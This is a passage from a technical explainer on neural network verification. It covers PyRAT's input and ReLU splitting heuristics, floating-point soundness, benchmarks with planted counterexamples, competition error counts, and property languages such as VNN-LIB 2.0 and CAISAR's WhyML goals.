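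The closer the property's limit is to the true maximum of y, the more pieces PyRAT needs. To prove y ≤ 2.01, it would have to cut x₁ into intervals about 0.01 wide near x₁ = 1. It could never prove y ≤ 2 by splitting inputs, although this property is also true. Every piece that includes the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 also includes inputs on both sides of a kink, and the band there always makes the computed bound slightly higher than 2.

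Durand's 2025 thesis *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, which is partly about PyRAT, cites a proof that splitting a region into finitely many pieces can bring the enclosure as close to the reachable set as desired. The proof requires that a smaller region never gets looser bounds than a larger region containing it. DeepPoly, one of the domains in PyRAT, does not always meet that condition, although Durand reports that repeated splitting with it works well in practice.

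### Choosing which input to split

The choice of which input to cut affects how many analyses a proof needs. If PyRAT had cut x₂ in the example instead of x₁, both halves would have had a bound of 8/3 and needed another cut, so the proof would have taken seven analyses instead of five. With several inputs and many levels of cutting, these differences compound.

The obvious rule is to cut the input with the widest interval. It takes no computation and is still in use. For example, the procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) halves the widest input whenever a query times out. But the rule ignores the network, and it doesn't determine which input to cut in the example, because both intervals are 2 wide. Durand gives a hypothetical case where one input ranges over [−2, 2] and the other over [−0.5, 0.5]. Cutting the narrow input once settles the property,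 but starting with the wide one takes three cuts.

PyRAT's own rule is ReCIPH, short for Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic, which Durand and his colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022. It reuses something the analysis has already produced. An analysis that keeps track of dependencies ends with two linear functions of the inputs, one below the output and one above it:

p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + c ≤ y ≤ q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ + d

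The slopes pᵢ and qᵢ tell how strongly each input moves the bounds. ReCIPH averages them, ignores the sign and multiplies by the width of the input's interval:

score(xᵢ) = (uᵢ − lᵢ) × |pᵢ + qᵢ| / 2

PyRAT cuts the input with the highest score. In the example, the zonotope result 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄ gives the bounds x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2. Both bounds have slope 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. PyRAT therefore cuts x₁, which is the better cut.

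The score measures how the current linear bounds depend on an input, which is a guess at how much cutting that input would improve the bound. Here x₂ scores 0, but it still affects the output: y equals the absolute value of x₂ when x₁ is 0, and cutting x₂ lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3.

When a property requires several outputs all to satisfy a condition, ReCIPH averages the scores over those outputs. When it is enough for one output to satisfy it, ReCIPH uses the scores of the output that is closest to doing so. If the user expects the property to be false, the sensible choice is the reverse, and PyRAT lets the user switch. (The version of the formula in the paper by Lemesle and colleagues sums over the outputs without the absolute value. Read literally, it would let a positive influence on one output cancel a negative influence on another, but they refer readers to the ReCIPH paper for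 the details.)

Durand tested the rule in PyRAT on true ACAS Xu properties, using the DeepPoly domain, and counted how many analyses each proof took. The third rule in the table, gradient smear, comes from an earlier verifier. It bounds the slope of the network itself over the region, which requires an extra backward pass for every cut.

| ACAS Xu property | Networks | Widest input | Gradient smear | ReCIPH |
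|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH outperformed the widest-input rule every time, by a factor of about 20 on properties 3 and 5 but only 1.3 on property 9. Gradient smear needed fewer analyses than ReCIPH on property 10 and only slightly more on properties 1 and 4. Its disadvantage in running time is larger because its backward passes are slow. On one network, computing the slopes for property 4 took 39 of the 51 seconds.

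The abstract of the workshop paper *ReCIPH* (2022) claims a reduction of "one to two orders of magnitude" in the number of subproblems. The ACAS Xu figures reach only the lower end of that range. The claim better fits the results on a sigmoid version of the mooring-line network, where ReCIPH cut the count from 147 to 5 on one property and from 1,613 to 23 on another.

These results concern proofs. Durand left false ACAS Xu properties out of the comparison because most took far longer. He notes that input splitting alone is poor at refuting properties. Unless a sampled point happens to be a counterexample, PyRAT has to keep splitting until some piece consists entirely of counterexamples. On the sigmoid network, one false property took 1,855 analyses with ReCIPH and more than 1.4 million with the widest-input rule.

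Durand points out that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the yearly competition from 2021 to 2024, has had a similar rule for input splitting since September 2022, which gives the idea some outside support. Splitting an interval into more than two parts, or splitting several inputs at once, sped up some proofs, but he found no general rule for when to do it. He also reports that an intern's attempt to learn a splitting strategy by reinforcement learning was inconclusive.

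CAISAR appears to use input scoring by default. Its command for starting PyRAT turns on splitting and selects a scorer called "coef", presumably the one that uses these coefficients.

### Splitting on ReLU units

The other form of branch and bound splits the behaviour of the network instead of the input region. PyRAT chooses one unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once assuming the unit's input is negative and once assuming it is positive. The unit is linear in each case, so its band and the resulting error disappear. With constrained zonotopes, PyRAT also adds the assumption to the constraints on the noise symbols, which improves the analysis of later layers. If one of the two cases remains undecided, PyRAT splits on another unstable unit within that case.

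In the example, suppose PyRAT starts with the unit that receives x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, y is just the other unit's output. Its band gives an upper bound of 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, y is x₁ + x₂ plus the other unit's output, and the bound is still 3. PyRAT has to split the other unit as well.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is positive too, y is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is negative, y is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

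This also takes five analyses, but the bound is now exactly 2. Splitting on ReLU units therefore proves y ≤ 2 as well, which no number of input splits could do.

The developers' claim that PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks relies on fixing the sign of every unit, after which the abstract domains represent the network exactly. This can take up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable units. Even then, the range of each subproblem depends on the sign constraints, and PyRAT finds that range by gradient ascent, which approaches the best bound without necessarily reaching it. A property that holds with no margin could therefore remain undecided.

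PyRAT again uses a score to choose the unit:

γ = (δ₊ + δ₋) × α

α measures how strongly the unit's approximation influences the output. For zonotopes, PyRAT gets it from the noise symbol that the unit added, which it can read off at the output. δ₊ and δ₋ measure how much the unit itself changes when PyRAT fixes it as positive or as negative. In the example, the symbols e₃ and e₄ both have a weight of ½ in y, so the two units tie.

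The score is quick to compute, but Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores two effects of fixing a unit: doing so can settle the sign of units in later layers, and the new constraint can reduce the error of other units in the same layer. Some competing tools spend more time choosing which unit to fix. According to Durand, α,β-CROWN ranks the units with a fast score, then computes actual bounds for the best few candidates before deciding.

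### When each method works

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, and ReLU splitting suits networks with many. Suppose a first-layer unit weights all its inputs equally. With five inputs, halving one interval shortens the range the unit receives by a tenth. With 3,072, as for a small colour picture, it shortens the range by one part in 6,144, and hardly any unit becomes stable. Halving every input once would produce 32 regions in the first case and 2³⁰⁷² in the second. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the "curse of dimensionality" and notes that it affects input splitting whatever rule chooses the input. Fixing a ReLU restricts many inputs at once because the unit depends on many of them.

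When a network has five inputs and hundreds of unstable ReLUs, splitting an input works better than splitting a ReLU. One input split narrows the range of nearly every unit in the network, while fixing a ReLU directly removes only that ReLU's error.

Whether input splitting works depends on the number of inputs, not the size of the network. One benchmark in the 2024 competition has networks with up to 68 million parameters that generate images and then evaluate them, but they take only five inputs, and PyRAT solved every instance by splitting those. There is no sharp limit on the number of inputs, though. Durand lists two other benchmarks on which PyRAT relied on input splitting even though the networks take hundreds of inputs.

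Lemesle and colleagues compared the methods on the same four sets of properties as in their single-pass tests. They ran all the tests with their own tool on one machine with a laptop-class processor and graphics card. They used a single thread, even for splitting, which is well suited to running in parallel. The time limit per property was 60 seconds for LinearizeNN, 116 for ACAS Xu and 100 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 tests used the graphics card. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, falsified and left open, and the total time.

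| Set (number of properties) | Zonotopes, input splitting | Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring lines (4) | 4 / 0 / 0 (95 s) | 4 / 0 / 0 (140 s) | 4 / 0 / 0 (95 s) |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 58 / 2 / 0 (123 s) | 58 / 2 / 0 (192 s) | 19 / 0 / 41 (2,521 s) |
| ACAS Xu (186) | 133 / 45 / 8 (3,377 s) | 138 / 47 / 1 (2,921 s) | 83 / 42 / 61 (11,022 s) |
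| CIFAR-100 (100) | not reported | 8 / 12 / 80 (8,216 s) | 32 / 12 / 56 (6,277 s) |

On the mooring-line network, which has seven inputs, input splitting and ReLU splitting perform about equally well. Over the four properties, zonotopes with input splitting needed 14,124 analyses at about 0.006 seconds each. Constrained zonotopes needed only 4,576, but took longer overall because each analysis took about 0.03 seconds. With ReLU splitting, the count fell to 2,300, which made up for the slower analysis. All three methods were more than ten times slower than hybrid zonotopes, which needed only 6.28 seconds on this small network.

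Input splitting did far better than ReLU splitting on LinearizeNN and ACAS Xu, whose networks have four and five inputs respectively. With input splitting and zonotopes, PyRAT settled all 60 LinearizeNN properties in about two minutes, so most of them were probably true and easy to prove once the input region was split. ReLU splitting left 41 of the 60 undecided, in networks with up to 500 unstable units.

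ACAS Xu is harder, and Lemesle and colleagues write that constrained zonotopes, the more precise domain, were faster overall there because their precision outweighed their extra computation. Timeouts account for much of the difference. If each unsettled property used its full 116 seconds, zonotopes spent 928 seconds on the eight they never settled. On the properties they did settle, zonotopes averaged about 14 seconds and constrained zonotopes about 15, but constrained zonotopes settled seven more.

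Splitting also found more counterexamples on ACAS Xu. A single pass refuted 13 properties, and input splitting with constrained zonotopes refuted 47. PyRAT computes tighter bounds for each smaller region and searches again for counterexamples, which makes it easier to find a violation confined to a small part of the original region.

On CIFAR-100, the result was the opposite. Input splitting with constrained zonotopes took more than two hours and proved only the eight properties that a single pass had proved. ReLU splitting proved 24 more, but left 56 of the 100 photographs without an answer. The attacks found 12 counterexamples at the start, and splitting found no more. If the 56 open properties each ran to the 100-second limit, they used 5,600 of the 6,277 seconds that ReLU splitting took, which leaves an average of about 15 seconds for each of the 44 that PyRAT settled. Lemesle and colleagues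 want to reduce the number of open properties with faster analyses, so that PyRAT can examine more cases before time runs out, and with a better choice of which ReLU to split.

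## When can a result of "verified" be trusted?

PyRAT's answer "true" depends on a mathematical argument and on the program that implements it. The argument is that safe rules for every layer give a safe enclosure of the outputs, and it assumes exact real numbers. The program uses rounded numbers, may contain bugs, and sometimes relies on other software that may also have bugs. So PyRAT could report a false property as proved even if the argument is correct.

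### Rounding errors

Most neural networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), the format has no odd whole numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 back. This matters for the following network:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, with x between 0 and 1

Over the real numbers, y equals x and can be as high as 1, so the property y ≤ 0.5 is false. A verifier that ran the box domain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would compute 16,777,216 for both ends of the interval entering the ReLU. It would then compute the interval [0, 0] for y and report the false property as proved, even though its rule for every layer is correct.

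PyRAT avoids this by computing, for each operation, one floating-point number at or below the exact result and another at or above it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the upper end of the interval entering the ReLU becomes 16,777,218, the next number the format can hold. The result for y is then [0, 2], which is wider than the true range but contains it, so PyRAT would not report y ≤ 0.5 as proved.

The constants here are exaggerated. With ordinary weights, one 32-bit operation is off by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, but a unit may add up thousands of products, and later layers can magnify the error.

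PyRAT's sound mode works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off to make the analysis faster. On a GPU, PyRAT can't change the direction of rounding, so it can't guarantee that its bounds are correct despite rounding errors. This affects large networks most, because they need a GPU. PyRAT used a GPU for all 32 of its CIFAR-100 proofs from ReLU splitting, so they hold only if no rounding error made a bound wrong enough to change the result.

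How likely a small numerical error is to make a result of "verified" wrong depends on the margins. If a bound clears its limit by 0.1, an error in the seventh digit will hardly ever matter. But branch and bound stops splitting a piece as soon as its bound clears the limit, however narrowly, and a proof can consist of thousands of pieces. A wrong bound on one piece invalidates the whole proof. Lemesle and colleagues don't report the margins of their proofs.

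The mode also matters for competition results. In 2025, the PyRAT team used a machine without a GPU and described the tool as "maintaining floating-point soundness". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists PyRAT on a machine with both a CPU and a GPU, and the team now claims floating-point soundness only "on CPU". The published scores don't show which proofs PyRAT made in sound mode.

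Hybrid zonotopes have a similar weakness on any hardware, because PyRAT uses an external solver for them that can make rounding errors. In the tests by Lemesle and colleagues, this solver was Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The four mooring-line proofs that used hybrid zonotopes therefore depend on Gurobi, although input splitting and ReLU splitting proved the same properties without it.

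A sound proof over the real numbers can still be wrong about the network that runs in a product, because that network rounds too. In the example, y is at least 0.5 in exact arithmetic whenever x is between 0.6 and 1, and a careful verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic could prove it. But when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, it outputs 0 for all those inputs. Networks converted to 8-bit integers have less of this problem because most of their arithmetic is exact. Lemesle and colleagues write that PyRAT accounts for the error of the remaining floating-point operations.

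### Hidden counterexamples

Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding, and they are hard to spot from results alone, because a verifier can wrongly report a difficult property as proved without anyone finding a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

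Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe a way round this: train networks for which the answer is known because someone has planted a counterexample. They built each test as follows:

1. They picked a random input, one of two classes as its correct label, and a size of change ε of 0.2 or 0.5.
2. They picked a point near a corner of the box around that input, with every value moved by at least 98% of ε.
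3. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and, at the same time, to resist adversarial attacks everywhere else in the box.
4. They attacked the finished network with much stronger attacks and discarded any test whose counterexample the attacks found.

The two aims of the third step conflict. Ordinary adversarial training corrects the network on new attack points in each round, which tends to undo earlier corrections. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it produced no hidden counterexamples. They solved this by training on up to 300 of the most recent attack points for each input. The resulting pockets of misclassified points are tiny. In one network, with ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only 0.00026 away from the hidden counterexample.

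The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 regular properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per property. The table shows how many false properties each one reported as proved, and the last column shows how many regular properties PyRAT proved. The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT figures are for splitting on units. Both tools made fewer errors with input splitting (7 and 4, respectively).

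| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023) | PyRAT | Regular properties proved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 40 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | not supported | not supported |
| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 of 180 |

The errors on average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average, came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It gave wrong bounds without warning when neighbouring patches overlapped or had gaps between them. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect the way their tool interacts with Gurobi, but the cause is still unknown.

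Lemesle and colleagues write, accurately, that PyRAT is one of two tools the benchmark found correct, along with the 2024 version of Marabou. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because PyRAT reached no conclusions on the networks where its rivals went wrong. It couldn't run the vision transformers, and on the others it proved nothing, not even the regular properties. The 34 regular properties it did prove belong to networks on which the benchmark found no errors by any verifier.

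The benchmark is also a coarse test. To see how large an error it would catch, Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the bounds of every layer. The first false proof appeared only when they shrank these by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they made the tools skip subproblems at random, they had to skip 38% to 45% to get a false proof. A rounding error, or a bug that makes bounds 5% too narrow, would probably go unnoticed.

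The 2026 competition gives better evidence for PyRAT. It included a new edition of the benchmark, with two larger networks and 60 properties. PyRAT proved 14 properties and found 7 counterexamples, with no wrong answers. Four other tools also proved 14, and no tool proved more. The organisers counted eight wrong answers against NeuralSAT and one against α,β-CROWN, although α,β-CROWN also found 45 valid counterexamples.

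SAT ReLU is another benchmark with known answers. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, generates 50 logical formulas that can be made true and 50 that can't, and encodes each as a network whose property fails exactly when the formula can be made true. In 2026, PyRAT refuted all 50 false properties and proved 39 of the 50 true ones, again without a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers in competitions

For most competition benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, they count a wrong answer against every tool that reported a proof. They also count missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, so the error counts below include some that are not false proofs.

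| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

SobolBox samples the network and reports a property as proved if the sampled outputs stay within the limits, a method its developer describes as unsound. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

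The organisers of the 2025 competition found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore reports two sets of scores, one that checks counterexamples exactly and one that accepts those that miss by up to a millionth. PyRAT's two wrong answers appear only in the second set. There, its accepted proofs drop from 1,074 to 1,072 while its number of counterexamples stays the same, so both wrong answers must be proofs contradicted by another tool's borderline counterexample. PyRAT may have been right both times. If the true maximum is just below the limit, the property holds, but a counterexample that misses by less than a millionth still passes the relaxed check.

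Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because such a tolerance can make two contradictory answers count as correct. A counterexample now has to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output, as computed by a fixed version of the same software, breaks the property exactly, the organisers can use the counterexample against tools that reported a proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses points. Cases like PyRAT's two from 2025 therefore no longer count against the tool that reported the proof.

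In the regular track of 2026, PyRAT reported 1,586 proofs and none was judged wrong, meaning that nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of them. The lack of a counterexample is strong evidence for the ACAS Xu networks, where three tools, including PyRAT, settled all 186 properties with the same totals of 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On other benchmarks it can be weak evidence. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision-transformer benchmark, of which α,β-CROWN proved 123 and PyRAT 70. No tool found a counterexample, so the organisers gave ACT full marks. ACT may be right, but Marabou's results looked just as good in 2023.

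### Checking PyRAT from outside

Because PyRAT is closed source, outsiders can't search its code for a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA, or confirm that the sound mode rounds every operation in the safe direction. They can still test it, as Zhou and colleagues did with the 2024 competition version. But if a test fails, only CEA and its partners can trace the error through the code, whereas anyone could have traced the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA, which is open source.

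PyRAT's Python interface lets users access the shapes it computed for each layer, so they can run the network on many sample inputs and check whether every intermediate value falls inside the computed bounds. ACT has this kind of check built in. A value outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but finding none only makes a gross error unlikely.

Running a second verifier is a stronger check, and CAISAR, which has already exposed a disagreement between verifiers, makes this easier. The second tool must be independent of the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs for the average-pooling networks because both relied on auto_LiRPA. PyRAT has its own implementation of its abstract domains, so it is a good choice for checking either of them. This method fails on the hardest properties, where only one tool can find a proof.

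A proof certificate would avoid that problem. It is a record of the reasoning behind a "proved" answer that a small, separate program can check. In the running example, the certificate that y is never negative could consist of the constraints and the two multipliers, both 1, from PyRAT's dual formula. Anyone could then redo the sum with exact fractions, without knowing how PyRAT found the multipliers or trusting its rounding. For a whole network, the certificate would also have to contain the band for every unstable unit and the complete list of pieces from branch and bound. The file could be very large, but checking it would require no search.

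Some verifiers already produce certificates, and the teams behind Marabou and NeuralSAT have both published work on producing them. Zhou and colleagues point out that each such method is tied to the verifier it was built for, so it can't be used to check results from the others. PyRAT can save the tree of splits it made, which is part of what a checker would need, but Lemesle and colleagues describe no way to export a full certificate. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, the competition's organisers list requiring tools to submit proofs as a long-term goal.

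## Which properties can users express?

A verifier can prove only properties that the user can write in its property language. PyRAT accepts VNN-LIB and its own notation. In both, the user gives bounds on each input and linear conditions on the outputs. This is enough to express local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, but not a comparison of two networks.

### A small property in VNN-LIB

The running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the original version of VNN-LIB, and in the layout that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, use for their own example, the property looks like this:

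```
; Input bounds
(assert (and (>= X0 -1.0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -1.0) (<= X1 1.0)))

; Output condition
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

X0 and X1 are the two inputs and Y0 is the output. The operator comes first, so (> Y0 2.5) means Y0 > 2.5. The last line is the opposite of the property because the verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions in the file at once.

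Negating a property swaps "and" with "or". In the third ACAS Xu property, which CAISAR's *acas xu* manual page uses as an example, an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so at least one of the other four scores must be lower. A counterexample therefore has to meet all four conditions Y0 ≤ Y1, Y0 ≤ Y2, Y0 ≤ Y3 and Y0 ≤ Y4, where Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". For local robustness, the photograph's class must beat every other class, so a counterexample needs only one class that beats it. The file for a network with 100 classes therefore joins 99 alternatives with "or".

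These files get long, since a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 6,144 bounds, two for each input value. Alberti and colleagues call them cumbersome to write and even harder to read and maintain.

A more serious limit is that the original VNN-LIB has names only for the inputs and outputs of one run of one network. Alberti and colleagues give an example that it cannot express, with two networks, nn₁ and nn₂:

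nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

This formula applies nn₁ twice, feeds the output of nn₁ into nn₂, and adds ε to an input of nn₂. Such combinations of networks occur in practice, for instance when one network estimates a distance and another uses the estimate to decide how hard to brake.

Verification researchers have worked around the limit by merging the networks into one large ONNX file and verifying that file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can't reuse results about one copy of a network for another copy. They also point out that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product. CAISAR also merges networks, so the second objection applies to it.

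Roy and colleagues list other faults in the original format. It has no official grammar, and verifier developers have implemented incompatible variants. Users also cannot specify whether they mean real or floating-point numbers, although a property can hold for one and fail for the other.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced the new version in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A 2.0 query names each network and declares the number type and shape of its inputs and outputs. The query below checks whether the outputs of two networks, each with five inputs and one output, can differ by more than 0.125. It omits the opening version-number line, and the comments stand for lines that repeat the pattern for the other inputs.

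```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [5])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))   ; and X[1] to X[4]
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))                      ; and the other four
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.125)
            (< (- Y[0] W[0]) -0.125)))
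```

The user passes the two ONNX files to the verifier separately, so the verifier analyses the files that the product will use. The phrase "isomorphic-to" means that g has the same structure as f but possibly different weights, for example after retraining. For two runs of the same network, the user writes "equal-to" instead. With either phrase, a verifier can transfer bounds from one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification much more efficient.

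A user can feed one network into another by setting the second network's inputs equal to the first one's outputs, just as the query above sets V equal to X. A query can also put conditions on values inside a network by naming an intermediate result in the ONNX file.

The number types partly address the rounding problem. If the query declares float32, a "proved" result must hold for 32-bit arithmetic. If it declares "real", the user lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. Roy and colleagues allowed this because many existing verifiers work that way and they did not want to exclude them.

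The standard also requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, and it does not convert between types. If an engineer compresses a 32-bit network into a version with 16-bit inputs and outputs, they can't compare the two directly in a query. They would have to declare everything as "real", which gives up the guarantee about rounding even though rounding is the main difference between the networks.

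Roy and colleagues also define the mathematical meaning of every query and have checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. Because ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, they list what a model format must supply, such as its number types and the function each model represents, and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. A query about an ONNX model therefore has a precise meaning only to the extent that someone has defined ONNX precisely.

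It is less clear which verifiers read the new version. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting it and that the 2026 competition would use it in benchmarks, but they did not name the teams. They thank Lemesle and Lehmann of PyRAT and Alberti and Girard-Satabin of CAISAR for suggestions, but that does not mean either tool will support the new version. The standard also lets a verifier declare that it accepts only queries about a single network, so a tool can read VNN-LIB 2.0 and still reject the query above.

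### The embedding gap

A property can also go wrong between the engineer's desk and the file. The ACAS Xu networks don't work in feet and feet per second. Before each run, other software scales every input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, and the scores that come out are scaled too. In the specification by Alberti and colleagues, the mean of the scores is about 7.52 and the range about 373.95. The limit of 1,500 on "clear of conflict" therefore becomes:

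(1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.991

A verifier that works on the network's own values has to use the scaled number 3.991, and the ACAS Xu files that come with the verifier Marabou contain scaled numbers like this. The difference between a property in real-world units and the same property on the network's scaled values is called the embedding gap. The original VNN-LIB has no place to record the scaling, so a reader of the file can't tell where 3.991 came from.

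Mistakes here are easy to miss. If a user forgets to scale the limit and writes 1,500 in the file, the verifier checks whether the real score stays below about 561,000. It may well find a sound proof of this, but that proof would not show that the score stays below the intended limit of 1,500.

In CAISAR, the user can write the scaling into the specification. Alberti and colleagues define one function that scales a value and another that converts it back, then state the property as a contract, the usual way to specify ordinary programs in Why3. The "requires" clause lists the conditions on the encounter in real units, including that the intruder is distant and slow. The body of the function scales the encounter, runs the network and converts the "clear of conflict" score back. The "ensures" clause contains the limit as the engineer would write it, `result .<= (1500.0:t)`.

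A colleague can then see and check the scaling. But the user still has to enter the right mean and range, and CAISAR does not check whether the software on the aircraft uses the same values.

### How CAISAR's language works

CAISAR's users write specifications in WhyML. A file contains a theory, which is a named collection of definitions and goals (statements to prove). WhyML is strongly typed, so it rejects a specification that, for example, compares a vector with a single number.

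CAISAR adds a few elements for machine learning. The function `read_model` loads a network from a file. In the specification, the network is a mathematical function from vectors to vectors, and `nn @@ x` is the output of network `nn` on input `x`. For a vector `v`, `v[i]` is the value at position `i`, counting from 0, and `length v` is the number of values. The function `read_dataset` loads a table of examples.

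The goal below, adapted from one by Alberti and colleagues, states the same property as the VNN-LIB 2.0 query. The lines between (* and *) are comments.

```
goal close_together:
  (* load the two networks *)
  let f = Model.read_model "original.onnx" in
  let g = Model.read_model "compressed.onnx" in
  (* the largest difference allowed *)
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  (* take any vector of five numbers ... *)
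  forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
  (* ... that all lie between 0 and 1 *)
  (forall i. 0 <= i < 5 -> 0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
  (* run both networks on it *)
  let y = f @@ x in
  let z = g @@ x in
  (* the first outputs differ by at most delta *)
  .- delta .<= y[0] .- z[0] .<= delta
```

The arrow means "implies", so everything before the last line is a condition on x. The type t is the type of floating-point numbers, and operators with a dot, such as `.<=`, work on that type. CAISAR needs the condition on the length of x to turn the vector into separate variables for the verifier. Both networks receive the same x, so the user doesn't have to state that two sets of inputs are equal. The user also states the property itself instead of its negation.

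The goal covers only the first output. Even if a user extended it to all outputs of a classifier, two networks within 0.125 of each other could still assign different classes. If the original scores two classes at 1.00 and 1.05, the compressed network could score them at 1.10 and 0.95. A verifier may also fail to settle a goal that a user can write. Every verifier that Alberti and colleagues ran on their version of this goal timed out.

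Local robustness needs a dataset, because the property applies to given inputs. Alberti and colleagues print a longer goal in which one network feeds another. With the second network removed and the names changed, it becomes a local robustness goal:

```
goal robust_photos:
  let nn = Model.read_model "classifier.onnx" in
  let photos = Dataset.read_dataset "photos.csv" in
  (* the size of change *)
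  let eps = (0.01:t) in
  (* for each photo e with label l *)
  CSV.forall_ photos (fun l e ->
    (* take any x of the same length ... *)
    forall x. has_length x (length e) ->
    (* ... whose values are in the permitted range ... *)
    FeatureVector.valid feature_bounds x ->
    (* ... and within eps of the photo's values *)
    ClassRobustVector.bounded_by_epsilon (x - e) eps ->
    (* for every class j other than l ... *)
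    forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> l ->
    (* ... l scores at least as high as j *)
    (nn @@ x)[l] .>= (nn @@ x)[j])
```

The user defines the permitted ranges, `feature_bounds` and `label_bounds`, elsewhere in the file. Each line of photos.csv holds a label followed by the values of one photograph. According to CAISAR's manual, the goal must hold for each example in the dataset, so a proof for 100 photographs does not cover any others.

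This goal is stricter than the definition of local robustness, which requires only that the network's decision stay the same. Because l is the label from the file, a photograph that the network already misclassifies is a counterexample even when unchanged. A user who wants the weaker property can compare the decisions on e and x, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues did in 2022 with a predicate called `robust_to`.

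### Kinds of property

The table groups the properties by what they relate. A functional property describes the required behaviour in terms of the task, and an equivalence property requires two networks to give nearly the same outputs.

| Kind | Example | Original VNN-LIB | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | An intruder close ahead never gets "clear of conflict" | Yes | Yes |
| Local robustness | No change of up to 0.01 per pixel alters the class of a given photo | Yes, one photo at a time | Yes, for a whole dataset |
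| Equivalence | A compressed network stays within 0.125 of the original | Only after merging the networks | Since version 2.0 (June 2024) |
| Composition | A second network still picks the right class when the first one's input changes slightly | Only after merging the networks | Since version 2.0 |
| Global robustness | No two nearby inputs, anywhere in the domain, get different classes | Only after merging two copies | Since version 5.0 (December 2025) |
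| Confidence-based | The same, but only where the network is confident | Only after merging two copies | Apparently since version 5.0 |
| Fairness | Changing only an applicant's sex never changes a loan decision | Only after merging two copies | Claimed in 2022, with no published goal |

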